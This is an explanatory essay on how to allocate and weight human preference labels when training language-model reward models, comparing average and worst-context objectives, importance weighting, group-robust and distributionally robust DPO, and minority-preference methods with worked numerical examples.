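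Collecting more responses per prompt can make sense when reading the context takes most of the labeller's time. After reading a 200-message conversation, a person can compare several pairs of replies in little extra time. Long conversations may also be rare contexts, so a developer might label several pairs for each long conversation and only one for each short prompt.

### Averages do not test the worst context

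Das and colleagues prove a bound on the largest gap at any context, but their experiments measure average reward accuracy and win rates. The other language-model experiments also report averages over prompts or benchmark questions. None of these experiments reports results for rare contexts separately, so none tests the theorem that random sampling can lead to errors in those contexts.

The two measures differ enough to change how one reads these results. In the milder two-feature example, correcting the rare context improves the average gap by only about 0.001. The theory therefore predicts almost no difference in averages when a pool has just one rare context, so the lack of a consistent advantage in Oh and colleagues' experiments doesn't contradict it.

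The same reasoning applies to favourable results. A difference of 18 percentage points on film reviews is too large to come from correcting one context in a thousand, so it must come from many contexts, a better mix of easy and hard pairs, or differences in training. The difference is evidence that active selection can reduce the number of labels needed, but not that it does so in the way the worst-context theorem describes.

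Ordinary test sets are also too small to reveal such errors. A random set of 100 prompts, the number Lin and colleagues used, has a 90% chance of containing no example of a context that makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts. A set of 2,000 would contain about two.

The only experiment here that measures the worst context uses synthetic data. Mehta and colleagues generated ten random reward functions with one number for the context and one for the response. They compared three methods, each with 25 initial labels and 500 in total:

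- AE-Borda, which chooses both the context and the first response;
- a method that draws contexts at random but chooses the first response optimistically, as AE-Borda does;
- random sampling of both.

AE-Borda had the lowest gap at both the median and the worst context. The method with random contexts chooses responses in much the same way, so AE-Borda's lead over it comes mainly from how it chooses contexts. But the reward functions were smooth, so a label in one context was informative about its neighbours. The experiment had no isolated context like the rare one in the two-feature example.

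A direct test on language models would need a pool with a known share of some rare kind of prompt, and a separate test set made up only of that kind. Distinguishing a policy that gives an acceptable answer 60% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time would take about 80 test prompts. If the rare kind makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts, finding 80 by random sampling would mean drawing about 80,000, so researchers would have to collect or write them deliberately.

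They would also need to repeat selecting the training labels many times. Oh and colleagues used three runs. With 1,000 random labels per run, there is about a one-in-four chance that all three runs would include the rare kind, which could make random sampling look safe.

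## Which contexts should count, and by how much?

When an average hides errors in a rare context, that is a defect only if those errors deserve more weight than their frequency gives them. Part of the dispute about sampling is therefore a dispute about the objective, and the same policy can look good under one objective and bad under another. The average gap weights each context by its share of use, ρ(x), while the worst-context gap ignores these shares. A third objective also weights each context by c(x), the harm done by a gap of 1 there:

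sum over x of ρ(x)·c(x)·gap(x).

The standard choice is to average over contexts, weighting each by how often it occurs. In their survey, Liu and colleagues define the goal of policy training as maximising the expected reward over the distribution of prompts. If losing a unit of reward is equally bad for every user, minimising the average loss also minimises the total loss, and giving a rare context extra weight increases it.

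One reason to focus on the worst context is that ρ is unknown. Developers have to label before release, when they can only guess what people will ask, and the mix of questions keeps changing afterwards. A bound on the worst gap holds for every mix. Some people would also defend such a bound as fair, since it gives a user with an unusual question as good a guarantee as anyone else.

Weighting contexts by c(x), how bad it is to lose reward in context x, still accounts for frequency but doesn't assume that all lost reward is equally bad. Under Bradley–Terry rewards, the gap between the better and worse response can be the same whether the worse one is clumsily worded or delays an ambulance. The weights ω(x) that Char and colleagues use can express this difference in harm, but a developer has to get c(x) from a source other than the comparisons.

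### Dividing 10,000 labels between two contexts

The following calculation is illustrative and doesn't come from any of the papers. Suppose two contexts share no features, and one makes up 99% of use and the other 1%. A developer can buy 10,000 labels, and the error in each context is 1/√n, where n is the number of labels from that context.

Random sampling gives the rare context about 100 labels. To minimise the average error, the developer should move labels between contexts until one more label would reduce the average equally in either. For a context with weight w and n labels, that reduction is about w/(2n^(3/2)), so n has to be proportional to w^(2/3). The rare context then gets 446 labels. Minimising the larger of the two errors would instead give it 5,000.

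| Division of labels | Labels (common, rare) | Error (common, rare) | Average error | Average if rare errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 9,900, 100 | 0.010, 0.100 | 0.0109 | 0.110 |
| Lowest average error | 9,554, 446 | 0.010, 0.047 | 0.0106 | 0.057 |
| Lowest worst error | 5,000, 5,000 | 0.014, 0.014 | 0.0141 | 0.028 |

Sampling in proportion to use isn't the best choice even for someone who cares only about average error. Moving 346 labels to the rare context halves its error and barely affects error in the common one. Average error falls by only 3%, though, which is a weak reason for a developer to build a selection system. Going on to 5,000 labels cuts the rare context's error by another factor of three but raises average error by a third.

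If an error in the rare context is 100 times as harmful as one in the common context, the rare context's weight becomes 0.01 × 100 = 1, against 0.99 for the common one, and the best division gives it 5,017 labels. If the error is only ten times as harmful, the rare context gets 1,782. The first figure almost matches the worst-error division, but only because the greater harm happens to offset the difference in frequency. If the developer instead minimised the larger of the two errors after multiplying the rare one by 100, the rare context would get 9,999 labels and the common context one. This objective leaves out frequency, so protecting 1% of use would leave an error of 1 in the context that makes up the other 99%.

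Dividing the labels equally gives an average error of 0.0141 however often the rare context comes up in deployment. Proportional sampling has a higher average error once the rare context exceeds 4.5% of use, and the division with 446 labels does once it exceeds 10.5%. A developer who is confident that the context will stay below 10% of use, and that errors there do no more harm than elsewhere, has no reason to divide the labels equally.

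Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, study this kind of problem for classifiers. They model the error on a group as

σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ,

where n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the total number, and δ is error that no amount of data removes. If the parameters are equal for all groups, the division that minimises the average error over-represents small groups. The example above is the case with p = 1/2 and no τ or δ.

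The τ term represents what a model learns about one group from all the data. With a fixed budget, it stays the same however the labels are divided between groups. So if most of the error comes from this term or from δ, moving labels between groups changes little. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports extensive evidence that the allocation of training data is crucial for some groups and irrelevant for others. It proposes using how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation to predict which case applies. For preferences, the angle between labelled and unlabelled feature differences plays a similar role.

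### Objections to the worst-context gap

Zhao and Jun confuse two meanings of "worst case" when they object that the worst-context gap covers only the hardest case. One is the largest gap over contexts, and choosing to measure that is a decision about who counts. The other is the largest loss over all possible problems, which is a limitation of the proofs that applies equally to many bounds on the average.

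That limitation can waste many labels. Suppose the true reward difference is 1 in both contexts of the example. With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.23, so proportional sampling already identifies the better response in the rare context almost every time. Another 4,900 labels there would make the estimate more precise but would rarely change the policy. If the true difference is 0.1, the policy picks the worse response about 31% of the time with 100 labels, 15% with 446 and less than 0.1% with 5,000. The number of labels should therefore depend on the size of the reward difference, as it does in Zhao and Jun's design. Rare contexts still matter, because Zhao and Jun want every pair in the pool ranked correctly, so a single mistake in a rare context counts as a failure for them too.

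Their other objection, that the gap ignores the ranking below the best response, does not apply to a greedy policy. It matters more when a KL penalty spreads probability over several responses. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and τ = 1. The trained policy's average reward is 1.58 if the reward model is correct and 1.42 if it swaps the two lower responses. With τ = 0.1, the swap lowers the average by less than 0.0001. The ranking also matters in best-of-N sampling. If a model writes the best response 3% of the time, four samples all miss it 89% of the time, and the selection is then among other responses. A developer can meet this objection by measuring the gap of the policy that users will get, instead of the greedy one.

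Neither objection rebuts the argument based on shifting use. The earlier policy has a gap of 10 on overdose questions and none elsewhere. Its average gap is 0.01 when these questions are 1 in 1,000, but rises to 1 if they become 1 in 10. The worst gap is 10 both before and after the change, but an average measured beforehand would not show how much the average could rise.

### Weighting the labels one already has

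A developer who can't collect more labels can change how much each one counts in training. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each comparison by ρ(x)/q(x), the context's share of deployment divided by its share of the labels. The weighted loss equals the deployment loss on average, but Rolf and colleagues warn that it can vary widely from one dataset to the next when a group is badly under-represented.

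Suppose the developer in the example has 9,900 common labels and 100 rare ones, and wants the two contexts to count equally. Each rare label gets a weight of 50, and each common label gets 0.505. If individual losses have the same variance in both contexts, the weighted average has about 25 times the variance it would have with 5,000 labels from each. It is as precise as an average over 396 labels drawn equally from the two contexts.

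Rolf and colleagues prove this more generally. Unless the weights are inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the loss in each group, some other combination of weights and allocation has the same average and a lower variance. When losses vary equally in all groups, it is best to collect labels in the desired proportions and weight them equally.

A weight changes how strongly training follows a label but not how much information the label provides. Suppose a rare context shares no features with other contexts and has ten labels, seven of which favour response a. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward difference is log(7/3), or 0.85, with a standard error of 0.69. Giving each label a weight of 100 multiplies the context's log-likelihood by 100, but the estimate stays at 0.85. If the developer also includes the weights in V, the calculated standard error falls to 0.069, but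 the true standard error is still 0.69. Weighting has no effect on a context without labels, because there is no log-likelihood to multiply.

Weights do matter when something pulls the estimate away from the labels, such as a ridge penalty or the KL penalty in DPO. A larger weight weakens that pull. This helps if the ten labels are representative, but if they happen to be misleading, the policy follows them further in the wrong direction.

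Label weights also matter when one set of parameters can't fit both kinds of context. Suppose, as before, that the features leave out urgency, so that z is 1 in common contexts and −1/2 in the rare one, although the first response is better in both. A positive coefficient on the remaining feature then gives the wrong answer in the rare context, and a negative one gives the wrong answer in the common ones. Reweighting the labels can change which contexts the model gets wrong, but getting them all right requires a better feature map.

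Work on classification limits what any such method can achieve. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, consider a majority and a minority group that count equally at test time. In the version closest to rare contexts, the same rule links inputs to labels in both groups, but the inputs are distributed differently. If the groups' inputs overlap little, every method's worst-case excess error is at least proportional to 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of minority examples. Halving this bound takes eight times as many minority examples, and extra majority examples don't lower it. Discarding majority examples until the groups are the same size achieves the same rate.

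This crude method often does well in practice too. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, it discarded 97% of the training data and reached 85.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 86.9% for the best method. But on MultiNLI, a language task, it was 9 points behind the best method, so majority examples can be informative about a minority. Chatterji and colleagues note that a method can beat the limit by exploiting further structure in how the groups are related. Linear rewards on good pretrained features would provide such structure.

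### Training for the worst group

Importance weighting needs a target distribution. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without one by dividing the comparisons into known groups and minimising the largest DPO loss of any group. Groups may be topics, tasks or kinds of people. The training algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group in proportion to its size, and a comparison from that group.
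2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss / share), where share is the group's fraction of the data and η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Update the policy on the comparison, scaling the step by the group's weight divided by its share.

The algorithm gives a group more weight as its losses accumulate. For a log-linear policy, the worst-group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√t after t steps. This rate describes only how well the algorithm fits the available comparisons, so for a group with three labels, it describes only the fit to those three.

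In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method had a lower worst-group loss than either ordinary DPO or weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. Its advantage over inverse weighting was smallest when the groups differed only in size, the case most like a rare context, and larger when one group was also harder to learn.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of the method based on IPO instead of DPO. The variant improved the worst country's loss and accuracy. But each country had between 309 and 712 questions, so none was rare, and the model already did badly on the two weakest countries before preference training. The result is therefore evidence that the method can help groups that are hard for the model, but not that it can make up for missing labels.

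A high loss is also an unreliable sign of a bad policy. The average loss can't fall below log 2, or 0.69, where people split evenly between two responses, but it can fall to 0.06 where 99% agree. A group full of near-ties may therefore keep receiving extra weight even though the policy already gives the best response. To prevent this, a developer would have to subtract the lowest loss achievable in each group, which is hard to estimate from a few labels.

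Worst-group training can also make every context worse. With the feature map that leaves out urgency, any positive weight raises the loss above 0.69 in the rare context, and any negative weight does so in the common contexts. The worst-group loss is therefore lowest at a weight of zero, where the reward model has no preference in any context. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and offer a compromise with the average, but they leave open how to set it.

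### Robustness without named groups

When developers don't know in advance which groups to protect, they can use distributionally robust methods, which minimise the highest average loss over all distributions within some distance (the radius) of the training distribution. A radius of zero gives the ordinary average, and a larger one moves the objective towards the worst case.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply this to reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO. For each small batch of comparisons, their method shifts weight towards those with the highest loss, and the radius limits the share of the weight that can move. They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench:

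| Radius | Hard chat | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 45.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.2 | 42.5 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 1.0 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

The gain in the average at a radius of 0.2 is about the size of the standard errors, 0.4 and 0.5. Reasoning improved, but hard chat, already the weakest category, got worse. For DPO, intermediate radii gave the best results on two other test sets, with a rise from 61.1 to 64.4 on one.

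Label noise may explain the collapse at a radius of 1.0, where all the weight in a batch can go to a single comparison. If the true reward difference is 1, a perfectly correct model has a loss of 0.31 when the labeller picks the better response and 1.31 when the labeller picks the worse one. The method would then shift weight to the misleading labels. Group methods are less sensitive to label noise because they average the loss over each group before comparing groups.

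*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues instead that robust training should mainly guard against noise in people's preferences, because that noise remains as developers collect more data, while uncertainty about prompts shrinks. That uncertainty does shrink for common prompts, but very slowly for a prompt that turns up once in 10,000 draws. If the prompts in deployment differ from those in the pool being sampled, collecting more data from that pool may not help at all.

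Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine protection against three kinds of shift. Their method reweights groups, perturbs the numerical representation of each prompt in whatever direction raises the loss most, and allows for a fraction of the labels to be wrong. They tested it on pairs built from a dataset of emotional text, with six groups found by clustering. After they changed the mix of groups, worst-group accuracy with Qwen2.5-0.5B was as follows:

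| Training method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2% |
| Group reweighting only | 76.8% |
| Prompt perturbation only | 80.4% |
| All three parts | 81.7% |

Reweighting groups made almost no difference by itself, even though the test changed only the mix of groups. With Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 83.39%, compared with 83.44% for DPO. Prompt perturbation probably helped because it adds the assumption that people's preferences stay the same when a prompt changes slightly, so one label also constrains the policy on neighbouring prompts. That assumption fails when a small change, such as a different dose in a question about medicine, affects which answer people prefer.

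Results for an earlier method are less consistent. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced a version of DPO that uses the Wasserstein distance to guard against shifts in the whole distribution of comparisons. In Jian and Yang's test, it raised worst-group accuracy by 2.8 points with Qwen but lowered it by 2.6 points with Llama. Both models are small, and the test used one constructed task.

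Their theory is consistent with the limit for classifiers. The bound on the error in the fitted parameters shrinks as 1/n^(1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many labels from that group.

### Rare contexts and minority tastes

Many of these methods were developed for groups of people, where the problem can be quite different. In a rare context, the policy is wrong because labels are missing. When some people have a minority taste, every context may have plenty of labels, but one reward function can't represent everyone because people disagree.

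Suppose 80% of users prefer long answers by a reward difference of 1, and 20% prefer short answers by the same amount. Across all labels, the long answer wins 64% of the time. A single reward model therefore converges to a difference of 0.57 in favour of long answers, and a greedy policy always gives long answers, even to the minority who prefer short ones. More labels from the same population would only make the estimate more precise.

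Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that this mismatch remains even with unlimited data. Their lower bound on the mismatch grows as the group's share of the labels falls and as its preferences become more distinctive. In an experiment with users simulated by GPT-4, they trained a single reward model on different mixtures of two groups. With equal numbers, it predicted the two groups' choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. With ten times as many users from the first group, accuracy rose to 72% for that group and fell to 42% for the other.

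Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group. They assign each user to the model that best explains that user's choices, refit the models, and repeat until the groups stop changing. They then train the policy by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the policy to raise it. On one dataset, the resulting policy beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A policy trained with a single reward model, fitted to equal numbers from both groups, scored 56.0% and 52.0%. They used only 50 test prompts, so each figure has a sampling error of about 7 points, but their method was ahead for both groups on all three datasets.

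A difference in taste between groups can become a problem of rare contexts. Ramesh and colleagues add a description of the group to the prompt, so the same question from two groups becomes two different contexts, and the reward model can represent both tastes. But if one group supplies few labels, its questions are now rare contexts, and more labels from that group would help.

Without such a description, the choice is harder. Correcting a rare context takes labels, but it doesn't require giving anyone else a worse answer. When two groups want different things but must share one response, any improvement for one makes the other worse off. Max-min training favours whichever group is doing worst, however small it is.
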